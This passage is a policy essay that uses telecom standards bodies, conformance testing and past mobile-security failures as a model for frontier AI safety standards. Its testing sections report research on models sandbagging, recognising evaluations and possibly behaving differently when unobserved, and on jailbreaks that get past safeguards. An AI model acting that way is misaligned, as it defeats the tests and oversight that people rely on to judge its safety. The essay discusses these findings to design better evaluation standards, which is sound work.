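One organization could also work at two speeds. The base standard would specify which risks developers must test for, who may see the results and what happens when a model fails. The committee would revise it every few years. The tests and passing scores would go into an annex that the committee could update every quarter, as Hassabis suggested for his Standards Body.

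3GPP's plenaries meet quarterly to approve change requests, so quarterly updates are realistic. If a new test took three months to write and stayed in force for three months, its assumptions would be three to six months old while in force. At 14 points a year, the gap would be 3.5 to 7 points, compared with 21 to 42 for the 18-month release.

But 3GPP allows quarterly changes to a frozen release mainly to correct mistakes, whereas an AI body would need to add new tests. Late additions are easier for AI developers than for chip makers, because developers run many safety tests near the end of a model's development and could add one with a few weeks' notice. Data center security can take many months to change, however, so requirements for it belong in the base standard.

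An AI standards body would also have to drop the FASMO test. The test favors fixing errors that are both frequent and serious, which makes sense for dropped calls, but the worst failures of a frontier model may be very rare. If a model gave useful help with a biological weapon once in a million conversations, the problem would not count as frequent, though a widely used model could still give such help several times a day.

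An AI standards body would have to decide whether a new test applies to models already available. A phone built for Release 15 doesn't become non-compliant when Release 16 comes out. But a better way to draw out a model's dangerous abilities may work just as well on last year's models as on new ones. Retesting an old model costs far less than training a new one, so requiring it seems reasonable. Retesting would do less good for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

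The objections to Europe's emergency measures would apply to every quarterly update, since outsiders would never have long to study a proposal. A possible compromise is to let urgent tests take effect quickly but expire after a year unless the full membership confirms them. This would limit the damage from a bad test, and developers who disliked a test would have to argue against it with a year of results available.

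### Updating when models improve

A committee that updates its requirements on fixed dates may do so too early when AI is advancing slowly and too late when it is advancing quickly. It could instead update them whenever models reach a certain level of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a version of this on 22 November 2026.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests using a measure from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and it shows how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, under which developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Before crossing each limit, they would have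 to reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Pachocki expects important new capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

There could be very little time to prepare. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed the figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki's range is 0.02 wide. OpenAI's models would have taken about 11 months to pass through it at the earlier rate, and would take about seven weeks at the recent rate. If a committee works on an 18-month schedule, the models could pass through the whole range between two of its meetings on requirements.

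The proposal improves on an ordinary update because developers would have to stop at the limit until the conditions for crossing it were met. The specification would then come before the product, as it does in telecom. A developer that wanted to build a stronger model would have a reason to help finish the safety work, whereas today it loses nothing if a committee is late. But it would also have a reason to accept a weak milestone. And if the commitment to stop were only voluntary, each developer would still gain by crossing the limit first, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

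Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. That lowers their perplexity per token, so Anthropic would appear closer to a shared limit than it was. Measuring per character would remove this distortion. The companies would still need a common set of texts that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI's published figures come from its own private code.

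Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but raises a more basic problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second phase of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149.

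A limit on pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that developers could use the wait to find better training methods. Progress might be faster than before once the limit was lifted.

Anthropic's alternative combines measurements of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new models. Independent evaluators would have access to each company's internal processes. This approach is harder to game than a single number, but members would also find it harder to agree on. They would have to decide what to do when one measurement crossed its limit and the others didn't.

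Whichever measurement a standards body chose, it would have to write the requirements for the next level before any model reached that level, as developers already try to do in their safety frameworks. A committee that started drafting only after a model reached the level would be just as late as one that worked to fixed dates.

### What counts as a new generation?

A rule that applies to each new generation of AI needs a way to identify one. In telecom, the ITU's performance requirements define each generation. AI developers choose their own version names, which are a poor guide to how much a model has improved. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4 scored 143 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 158 a year later, a rise of 15 points with no change in the main version number. Opus 5 came two months after that and scored only four points higher than Opus 4.8.

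Lawmakers have often used computing power instead. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, so a regulator can find out which models to watch well before anyone can test them.

Anthropic cast doubt on the higher threshold on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent improvements came from better algorithms and that relying on 10^26 alone would miss some capable models. He said such a threshold had already left the Hugging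 Face break-in outside the rules.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish thinks the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, though outsiders can't check the comparison because other developers keep their figures secret.

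Computing power remains relevant despite the disclosure. On the forum LessWrong, a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that "most" would still be accurate if the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26. But as algorithms improve, any fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models. If developers needed only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same capability, cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset about two years of progress. After that, the lower threshold would miss models as capable as those the higher one misses today.

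Counting only new pretraining runs would not work either, because a developer could improve a model a great deal without better pretraining, as Anthropic did with the three Sonnet models.

A standards body could base its requirements on computing power and capability instead of model generations. Developers would notify it before any training run above 10^25 operations. They would repeat the full set of safety tests whenever a model scored at least five points higher than the last one they had fully tested, regardless of the model's name. On Epoch AI's figures, a developer that had fully tested Opus 4 would have repeated the tests for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, but not for Opus 4.1, 4.7 or 4.8.

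The scores are not precise enough to apply such a rule mechanically. Opus 4.6 scored 5.01 points more than Opus 4.5, but Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for Opus 4.5 alone is almost five points wide, so a developer could easily argue that it had stayed below the threshold. The body could reduce these disputes by using the top of the range for each new model, though this would lead to some unnecessary tests. It could also require a full retest at least once a year, even if the score had barely changed.

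## Testing whether a product meets the standard

A rule about when to retest a model is useful only if the test gives reliable results. Telecom has had decades to develop such tests. 3GPP writes tests to accompany its specifications, accredited laboratories run them, certification schemes check the results, and many network operators refuse uncertified phones.

### From specification to certificate

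A conformance test is a defined procedure that shows whether a product meets a specification. RAN5, a 3GPP working group, writes these tests for phones. Genoud's *Ensuring Device Compliance to Standards* describes how a task force of 23 experts then turns the tests of a phone's messages into software. Laboratories run this shared software on their test equipment, so a phone should get the same result wherever its maker sends it.

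The tests are usually finished after the specification. RAN5, 3GPP's testing group, began drafting its 5G radio tests in August 2017 and issued the first approved version in September 2018, three months after 3GPP completed standalone 5G. The history in ETSI's *5G; NR; User Equipment (UE) conformance specification; Radio transmission and reception* (2023) lists dozens of changes that December. The delay did little harm because operators didn't open 5G networks for phones until April 2019. With a similar delay, an AI developer would be selling the model before the tests were ready.

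Two schemes certify most phones. The Global Certification Forum (GCF) certifies more than 600 products a year and uses over 65 accredited laboratories in 11 countries (O'Shea, *GCF and the Test Industry*, 2025). The other scheme, PTCRB, charges $1,500 to $15,000 for a certificate, and laboratories charge separately for testing (PTCRB, *Industry Certified*). No law requires certification, and PTCRB's *Program Management Document* (2025) only recommends it to companies that want their devices to work on member operators' networks. But PTCRB also says that its full operator members require it for all devices, so a manufacturer without a certificate loses those networks' customers. Operators have a stronger reason to require certification than buyers of AI models do, because a faulty phone can disrupt service for everyone nearby.

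Testing laboratories also need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratory competence. PTCRB's *Test Labs* describes regular comparisons of laboratories' results and penalties ranging from probation to loss of authorized status.

GCF allows manufacturers to run their own accredited laboratories. AI developers, who already do most of their own safety testing, would probably like the same arrangement, but it is safer for phones. If a phone wrongly passes, its owner will soon notice dropped calls, and GCF has also required trials on real networks since 2007. If a model wrongly passed a test for biological-weapons risks, the error might go unnoticed until somebody misused the model.

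### One radio requirement, from limit to result

A phone that transmits too strongly can interfere with other users, and one that transmits too weakly loses contact with the base station sooner. 3GPP's *6.2.2 UE Maximum Output Power* sets the maximum power of a 4G phone in most frequency bands at 23 dBm (about 200 milliwatts), plus or minus 2 dB. Because decibels are logarithmic, this tolerance allows a maximum power between about 126 and 316 milliwatts.

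To test this, the laboratory connects the phone's antenna socket to a machine that imitates a base station. The machine keeps sending the phone commands to raise its power, waits at least 200 milliseconds for it to reach the maximum, and then measures the average power over at least one millisecond. The laboratory takes this measurement in normal conditions and at four combinations of extreme temperature and voltage. It also varies the frequency, channel width and transmission size. Testing three frequencies, three widths and two sizes in all five conditions requires 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 90 measurements for one band.

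The phone passes if its readings are between 20.3 and 25.7 dBm, which is 0.7 dB wider on each side than the requirement. The extra margin probably allows for measurement error. A 3GPP working document from 2025 gives a measurement uncertainty of 0.7 dB for similar 5G tests at frequencies up to 3 GHz.

Suppose a phone's power must not exceed 25 dBm and the laboratory's measurement can be off by up to 0.7 dB. A phone that reads 25.5 dBm passes, because its true power could be as low as 24.8. At 25.8 it would fail, because its true power would be at least 25.1. This rule gives the manufacturer the benefit of the doubt, which is reasonable when a slight excess does little harm. A safety test could instead tighten the limits by 0.7 dB, so that a product passed only when the laboratory was sure it complied.

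### Security tests for network equipment

3GPP's security tests are a closer parallel to AI safety than its radio tests, because a security weakness could be anywhere in a product, whereas transmission power is a single number. 3GPP writes security assurance specifications for network equipment, and each contains requirements and test cases. One specification applies to all products, and others cover particular network functions.

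The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, built the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) around these documents. GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2022) explains that the manufacturer first writes down how it designs, tests and updates its equipment, and declares that this meets the GSMA's requirements. Outside auditors then check the procedures and whether staff follow them. A manufacturer that misses even one requirement fails the audit. A pass lasts at most two years, or less if the company changes its procedures.

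Next, a laboratory tests a particular product against 3GPP's test cases. It also looks for evidence that the manufacturer followed the audited procedures when building it. Without this check, a company could pass its audit with one team and build the equipment with another.

GSMA's current rules, the *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2025), require the laboratory to be independent of the manufacturer. Tests can take place on the manufacturer's premises, but the laboratory's own evaluators must run them and confirm that the product is the declared version. They must record the set-up in enough detail for someone to rebuild it, and give written reasons for treating any test case as inapplicable. Their report covers one release of the product and one version of the security specification, and an update to either may require a new evaluation.

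Each operator reads the NESAS report and decides for itself whether the product is secure enough, since NESAS does not certify that. The tests also assume an attacker of moderate ability, so good results are weak evidence of protection against a foreign intelligence service.

Manufacturers join NESAS voluntarily unless a government requires it. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has made its own version of NESAS the only permitted certification for critical components in the 5G core network. This requirement applies from 1 January 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Mavenir Secures First 5G Packet Core Certification Under Germany's BSI NESAS Scheme*. The state thus added penalties to an industry scheme that began without them, and an AI scheme could plausibly follow the same path.

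### A limit on help with cyberattacks

A testing laboratory could not yet run a pass-or-fail test for a requirement that a frontier AI model must not give substantial help to somebody breaking into a company's network.

Testing would first require a threshold in place of the word "substantial". *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management. Most of the companies' thresholds described a catastrophe to avoid, and different companies defined the same risk differently. They rarely explained why they had chosen a particular threshold. Aviation, by contrast, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

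OpenAI's framework counts only marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline includes rivals' models, each new model may add very little danger even as the total grows. A standard would have to set a fixed baseline, perhaps what an attacker could do without any AI.

A committee could set a numerical threshold, such as requiring a model to fail at least 90 percent of its attempts to break into a specified simulated network. But nobody can estimate real-world damage from that test result as well as engineers can calculate a phone's interference from its power. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks also leave unclear how test results translate into the likelihood or severity of harm.

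The second difficulty is getting the same result twice. A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a laboratory has to estimate its success rate. Suppose the limit on that rate is 10 percent and the attempts are independent. A model that fails all 10 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To be equally confident that the rate was below 10 percent, the laboratory would need to see 29 failures in a row.

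If developers got the benefit of the doubt, as phone makers do, a model that succeeded in three of 10 attempts would pass. A model exactly at the limit would succeed at least that often about 7 percent of the time, so the laboratory couldn't be 95 percent sure of a violation. Who benefits from uncertainty therefore matters much more for AI than for phones, because the uncertainty is much larger.

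Repeating the test in another laboratory is harder still if the details have to stay secret. A phone designed to pass the published power test complies with the standard, but a model trained to refuse the exact requests in a published test may still help with other harmful requests. Laboratories could publish the method and build a new simulated network for each test, but they would have to run an older model on every new network to check that the difficulty had not changed.

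### Pushing a model to its full ability

The base-station simulator can order a phone to transmit at full power, but no command makes an AI model perform at its full ability. The score depends on the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and how much computing the tester pays for. Ziosi and colleagues note that some developers, such as Google, test models with scaffolding, which is software that helps a model use tools and work through a long task. A model that breaks into the network clearly has the ability, but one that fails might still have succeeded with a better-equipped tester.

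A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute studied more than 30 systems for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the institute found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. That finding is a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. In December 2025, the institute also tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. A standard would have to specify which method laboratories must use and how much sandbagging it is allowed to miss.

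A standard could at least set a minimum testing effort by requiring laboratories to switch off the safeguards, provide specified tools, make a certain number of attempts and spend a certain amount on each. Two laboratories would then test a model about equally hard, although a determined attacker might try harder.

The laboratory would also have to test the model with its safeguards on, since the requirement concerns the help that users receive. In December 2025 the British government reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they had tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. A committee could require safeguards to withstand a team of a given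 size and skill for a set time, such as 100 hours. However, a team that found a jailbreak after that time could publish it, and others could then use it within minutes.

### Keeping a certificate valid

Phones change after certification as well, and T-Mobile requires a new certification when a manufacturer updates a device's hardware or software. PTCRB saves work by certifying the radio module separately. A company that builds a certified module into a payment terminal typically has to test only the module's connections to parts such as the antenna, SIM card and power supply.

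Treating a certified AI model like a certified radio module could be dangerous, although a developer would like to do so. A radio module does much the same job in every product, but the same AI model may be able to do things it couldn't do in the test if it gains internet access, or permission to work for a week instead of an hour. A certificate would have to specify the tools, time limits and safeguards as well as the model.

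Under ISO 14971, a medical device maker that relies on the risk analysis of a similar device must systematically assess how the differences between the two could create hazards. Meta and Anthropic also used comparisons with earlier or similar models to decide how much testing a new model needed, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the companies assessed the differences in this way.

### When a model recognizes the test

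The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Such evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it breaks a rule to finish a task, while the network test measures what it can do.

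The model may have suspected it was being tested without being sure, and the figure by itself doesn't show that this suspicion made it behave better. But good behavior in a test becomes harder to interpret, because the model may behave well only when it thinks somebody is checking.

A standard should require developers to report how often a model suspects it is being tested, both during tests and during ordinary work. If the figure were 96 percent in both, the suspicion would not distinguish tests from real use, and the model's behavior in tests would be a reasonable guide. If it were 96 percent in tests but 5 percent in ordinary work, the model could behave well in nearly every test and differently in most of its real work.

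Emissions testers have faced the same problem. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and fully switch on their pollution controls only during it. Independent researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately, so investigators could look for it in the code. An AI model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can find that behavior by reading the model's billions of numbers.

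Measurements from real use would help with AI as well. Evaluators could examine a sample of a model's ordinary tasks, with personal details removed, and compare its behavior there with its laboratory results. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) includes audits before release, monitoring during use, and incident investigation in its account of oversight. But monitoring finds a problem only after the model is in use, so it suits frequent small failures better than a single catastrophic one. Developers could get an earlier warning by monitoring a model's internal use before they release it.

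### Results or process?

The phone power limit is a requirement on results. The manufacturer can design the transmitter however it likes, provided the measured power is within the limit. A requirement on process covers how a company works, such as which tests it runs, how quickly it reports incidents and whether it passes its audits. NESAS combines both kinds of requirement.

Most risk management standards are about process. Under ISO 31000, for example, senior managers are responsible for risk, and an organization should check whether its existing controls work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But the standard does not prescribe particular tests, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. The safety frameworks are more specific. They name particular dangers, use quick tests to decide when longer ones are needed, and often provide for incident reports and outside experts.

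Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two, which is sensible because each supplies much of what the other lacks. But their comparison covers only what the documents contained in 2025, and a company may ignore even an excellent document.

The main objection to process requirements is that a developer can meet all of them and still release a dangerous model. It might run a weak test, describe it honestly and pass the audit. Requirements on results avoid this in principle, since they concern the danger itself. But if the test can't detect the danger, a certificate may be worse than none, because customers and regulators will be less cautious.

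Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. For example, a model that fails to break into a hard simulated network may still be able to do it. A test that reveals a dangerous ability could therefore trigger stronger safeguards automatically, but developers should still have to report incidents, maintain security and do further testing when a test reveals none.

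| Requirement | What an inspector would check | Can a body standardize it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents within a fixed number of days | Dates in the developer's records | Yes |
| Record every safety test in a common format | Model version, tools, safeguards, attempts and omitted tests | Yes, on the pattern of NESAS |
| Use competent, independent evaluators | Accreditation, ownership and contracts | Partly; ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories in general, but they also need agreed AI tests |
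| Make a minimum effort to draw out a model's abilities | Tools, number of attempts and spending | Yes, with frequent updates |
| Add safeguards if a model passes a specified cyberattack test | The test result and the safeguards | Yes, as a trigger |
| Show that a model cannot substantially help an attacker | No reliable test exists | No |
| Show that a model behaves the same outside tests | Behavior in tests and in real use | No, though developers could start reporting the figures |

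A standards committee should probably start with a common format for test records. Without one, the outside auditors that developers must hire by 31 December will each have to decide what to ask for. The GSMA already requires at least 21 items in a NESAS report, including the exact product version, the tools used and the reasons for any unfinished test. The committee could adapt that list for AI without first agreeing on how dangerous a model may be.

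## How mobile standards handled security and health risks

A phone can pass every conformance test and still be unsafe if the standard itself has a fault. Mobile standards have had several serious faults, mostly in the parts that keep calls private and check who is connecting. The industry's response to these faults is the closest telecom has to a safety record. Companies eventually fixed most of the known ones, though often not until the next generation of the technology. The rules on health and emergency calls came from outside 3GPP.

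### What each generation repaired

In 2G, the network checked that a phone belonged to a subscriber, but the phone had no way to check the network, according to *Cheatsheets for Authentication and Key Agreements in 2G, 3G, 4G, and 5G* (2021). Anyone who could imitate a base station could therefore get nearby phones to connect. The one-way check protected operators from people who made calls without paying, but subscribers, who had no seat on the committees, got no equivalent protection.

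In 1999, while 3GPP was planning 3G, its security group listed 2G's weaknesses, starting with attacks using false base stations. Networks also sent each other encryption keys unprotected, some did not encrypt calls, and 2G had no flexible way to improve its security. ETSI's *Security Principles and Objectives* (2000) reprints the list. In 3G, the phone and the network verify each other and can detect tampering with their control messages. These fixes reached subscribers when the first commercial 3G network opened in 2001, ten years after the first 2G (GSM) network.

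Subscribers waited longer for privacy. Every SIM card holds a permanent number, the International Mobile Subscriber Identity (IMSI), that identifies the subscriber. Networks normally use temporary numbers instead, but up to and including 4G, a phone would send its IMSI unencrypted if a network requested it. Devices known as IMSI catchers exploit this to find out who is nearby. The 1999 list promised "a more secure mechanism" for 3G, but neither 3G nor 4G stopped IMSI catchers. A mechanism that could stop them arrived only in 2018, with 5G's Release 15.

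In 5G, the phone can encrypt the subscriber's permanent number with a public key from their home operator, and only that operator holds the private key to decrypt it. The phone adds new random data each time, so the encrypted number keeps changing and an eavesdropper can't use it to track someone. *Protecting Subscriber Identifiers with Subscription Concealed Identifier (SUCI)* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, notes that the country and operator codes stay readable because networks need them for routing, so a foreign visitor may still stand out.

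### Two ciphers made weak on purpose

GSM's designers secretly developed its ciphers, the methods for encrypting calls, in the late 1980s. They deliberately made one, A5/2, weaker than the other, A5/1. According to *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm* (2010), the idea was to sell equipment with A5/2 to the Eastern bloc and keep A5/1 for Western Europe. Western governments restricted exports of strong encryption at the time.

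In 1999, researchers already expected that an eavesdropper could break the A5/2 cipher in real time, and in August 2003 another team published a practical attack. Phones used the same keys for A5/2 and A5/1, so the weakness in A5/2 also endangered calls encrypted with A5/1. The following May, GSMA's *A5/2 withdrawal from handsets* (2004) proposed fixing this by removing A5/2 everywhere. A paper submitted to 3GPP that year warned that doing nothing would expose operators to fraud and unreliable billing as well as eavesdropping, so they had commercial reasons to act.

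Removing the A5/2 cipher from phones still took three more years. Osmocom's *Withdrawal of A5/2 algorithim support*, an open-source project's timeline based on 3GPP meeting reports, shows what caused the delay. In July 2006, some manufacturers were reluctant to remove the cipher because operators, mainly in North America, still used it. The GSMA told operators that no encryption would be better than A5/2. Some people then worried that phones would alarm customers by showing that their calls were not encrypted, though operators could turn that warning off. By July 2007, 3GPP had approved changes that banned A5/2 from phones, and the GSMA considered the work finished.

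A stronger cipher, A5/3, had existed since May 2002. It was due in phones and networks by October 2004, but in May 2007 the GSMA's security group found "virtually no support" for it. Engineers first reported successful tests on a live network in November 2009, using ten phones from seven manufacturers. Phone makers and operators had nothing to gain from adding the cipher until the other side supported it too. 3GPP had solved this kind of problem many times for new services, but neither side expected extra revenue from being first to adopt A5/3.

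The other weak cipher, GEA-1, encrypted 2G data connections starting in the 1990s. Its designers kept it secret too, until an anonymous source gave it to a group of European researchers, who concluded in 2021 that its weakness was deliberate. In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021), one of them compares the odds of an accident to those of getting all six German lottery numbers right twice in a row. GEA-1 used 64-bit keys but gave only about 40 bits of security, which made it roughly 17 million times easier to break than its key length implied. Leurent's *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2* reports that the researchers tried a million random variants of the key set-up and found none nearly as weak. It also notes that France allowed exports of 40-bit encryption in the 1990s.

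3GPP had agreed to remove GEA-1 from phones in 2013, but the researchers found it in Android phones and iPhones that were current in 2021. They did not think it still posed a serious threat, because most traffic had moved to 4G and had extra encryption. The greater worry is that certification had evidently failed for eight years to keep a banned cipher out of phones.

Before the ban, certification could not have helped, because a phone that ran the GEA-1 cipher exactly as specified would have passed a conformance test. Only someone who examined the cipher itself could find the weakness, and secrecy kept most outside experts from doing so for about two decades. An AI standards body that keeps its test questions secret should still let independent researchers inspect them in confidence. Otherwise, nobody outside the body would know if a test was too easy.

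### Why SS7 is still in use

When a subscriber travels abroad, the foreign operator has to check with the home operator before serving the phone, and the home operator needs to know where to send calls. Operators have long exchanged this information through Signaling System 7 (SS7). Engineers designed it in the 1970s for a small group of telephone companies that trusted each other, so it does little to check whether a message is genuine. Many more companies have access to it today, and someone who misuses that access may be able to locate subscribers or intercept their texts.

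The industry has long known about this kind of weakness. 3GPP's 1999 list included keys passing unprotected between networks. In February 2008, the GSMA's security group reported that another group would soon discuss two ways to protect SS7, "if they choose to do something". In 2022, an independent expert report for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still described critical flaws in SS7 and in Diameter, which took over much of SS7's role in 4G. The agency resisted releasing the report, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained and published it after a two-year legal fight, according to Newsroom America's *EPIC Releases CISA Report Confirming Critical Vulnerabilities in U.S. Telecom Networks* (2026). Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the US government also heard in 2022 that weaknesses in the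 country's networks had created a "perilous" situation.

An operator can filter out suspicious SS7 messages, but it can't drop SS7 on its own, because its customers would lose service in any country whose networks still depended on it. Companies follow 3GPP's standards reliably because they need to connect with each other, and the same need makes them keep accepting SS7, even though it is old and insecure.

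Old radio networks last for similar reasons. AT&T switched off its 2G network in 2017, but many operators elsewhere have kept theirs for old phones, alarms and payment terminals. Since 2018, the EU has required new car models to call for help automatically after a crash. The built-in phones mostly used 2G and 3G, so closing those networks can itself create a safety problem. 3GPP still maintains the 2G specifications. ETSI's *Specification of the A5/3 encryption algorithms for GSM and ECSD* (2025) is part of Release 19, which otherwise covers late 5G.

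A new generation therefore protects people only while their phones are using it. When a 5G phone falls back to 4G, it loses the encryption of its permanent number. 3GPP's decision to finish an early version of 5G in 2017 made this worse for several years, because that version relied on 4G core networks. According to *European 5G Security in the Wild* (Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2023), only 22 of about 176 commercial 5G networks worldwide were standalone, meaning they didn't rely on a 4G core, by the end of 2021. The team recorded signals between phones and two operators' 5G networks in six Spanish cities. It found no standalone 5G, and the phones sent their permanent numbers unencrypted, as on 4G.

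### Protections that operators can leave off

Even a standalone 5G network may not conceal its subscribers' identities. Phones and network equipment must support concealment, but operators decide whether to turn it on. They can also choose the "null scheme", in which the phone goes through the procedure without encrypting the identity. Many other protections are optional in the same way. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) cites a test in which many European networks still accepted connections with no encryption on the radio link.

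Eleftherakis, Otim and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Privacy in 5G Stand Alone Networks*, compared optional and mandatory protections in four private networks that one large operator ran in a Spanish city. Only the three standalone networks concealed the permanent number. All four left the control messages between phone and base station unencrypted, which 3GPP allows. The mandatory protections did better, with three of the five working in every network. But one standalone network and the non-standalone one kept the same temporary number for up to two days, and all four omitted part of a check that should stop an attacker from switching a phone to weaker security.

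Four networks from one operator can't show what is typical. In *5G-Shark*, Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent studies and judged that concealment still appeared to be largely absent from live networks. Overall, the evidence suggests that making a protection mandatory helps a good deal, but that somebody also has to check the network after the operator configures it. Phone certification doesn't include this check, and neither does NESAS, the security scheme for network equipment, which tests products before operators install them.

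Mutual authentication has spread more widely than concealment because a 3G phone normally refuses a network that fails its authentication check. If an operator left the check out, its customers would lose their connections. A network still works without concealment, which protects subscribers from being tracked. Subscribers can't easily tell whether concealment is on, so an operator that leaves it off is unlikely to lose business. Telecom therefore has the same enforcement problem as AI whenever a requirement protects people but isn't needed for a connection.

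Neglect probably explains weak security as much as cost does. According to GSMA's *Security Algorithm Deployment Guidance* (2022), the vast majority of operators may be unaware of its recommendations and probably use their suppliers' default settings. The guidance still tells operators to phase out COMP128-1, a method of checking SIM cards that researchers broke in 1998.

Businesses that build products on an AI model would probably accept the defaults too. A standard should therefore require developers to supply models with the safeguards on, and to record who turns any off and why. Inspectors should examine the model as customers use it, because testing the developer's recommended settings would miss changes customers had made.

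### Limits and duties from outside

3GPP limits a phone's maximum power to about 200 milliwatts mainly to control interference. The limits that protect health come from the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), a scientific body in Germany that takes no industry funding. It published its main guidelines in 1998 and revised them in 2020. For the head and torso, ICNIRP limits public exposure to 2 watts per kilogram, averaged over any 10 grams of tissue, so those 10 grams may absorb at most 20 milliwatts. This is a tenth of the level at which ICNIRP expects heating to do harm.

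National regulators turn such guidelines into law. The EU's limits follow ICNIRP, while the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has its own limit of 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over 1 gram of tissue. 3GPP's engineers don't set these limits, but they make compliance possible, for example by allowing a phone to transmit below its normal power when it is close to the body.

Regulators can also stop sales of a product that has passed every other test. In September 2023, France's radio agency ordered Apple to stop selling the iPhone 12, which had been on the market for almost three years. The agency had measured 5.74 watts per kilogram in a test for phones held in the hand or carried in a pocket, above the limit of 4. Apple disputed the result but sent French users a software update that reduced the phone's transmission power, and the agency accepted the update within weeks.

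Some scientists think ICNIRP's limits are too lenient because they are based only on heating. But the limits at least apply to a quantity that laboratories can measure. An independent body for AI could not yet set a comparable limit, because no test result translates into a known amount of harm. It could, however, decide which dangers developers must test for and how much effort they must spend on testing.

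3GPP's standards cover some duties that its members would not have chosen, such as emergency calls and lawful interception. An operator earns nothing from carrying an emergency call from a phone without a subscription, and building a system for police wiretaps costs money. Under 3GPP's rule on national requirements, the technical groups have to include such duties as options without debating them, so a company that objects to one has to take that up with the government.

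The rule has worked well for getting such duties into the standard. In its 1999 list, 3GPP included as a weakness of 2G that its designers had added interception as an afterthought, and later generations planned for it from the start. Interception takes some extra work in 5G, because the encrypted and temporary numbers that hide subscribers from eavesdroppers also hide them from the police. *P3LI5* (2023) describes the part of the core network that lets an authorized agency find out which number belongs to whom.

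But these duties can make networks less secure. The FCC requires networks to complete emergency calls from phones they can't authenticate, so they skip their normal checks. Bartock and colleagues note that the phone may reveal its permanent number. Interception systems also attract spies. In 2024, the US government said hackers linked to the Chinese state had broken into several phone companies and copied information that was subject to American court orders.

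When a mobile standard includes an option for one country, operators in other countries can use it too. The GSMA recommends that operators prohibit unencrypted connections, with possible exceptions for emergency calls from phones without a SIM card and for countries that ban encryption. But equipment everywhere has the setting that allows these connections, and some operators have used it where neither exception applied. If a government required AI developers to build a way to turn off a model's refusals for its own security agencies, the standard should restrict that option to those agencies, because other customers might otherwise get access to it.

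Governments also share the blame for A5/2 and apparently GEA-1, since export controls gave designers a reason to weaken them. An AI body that copied 3GPP's rule should change it slightly, because a committee that may not discuss a requirement can't warn anyone that it is dangerous. Members would still have to include whatever the law required, but they could publish their view of how an option would affect safety.

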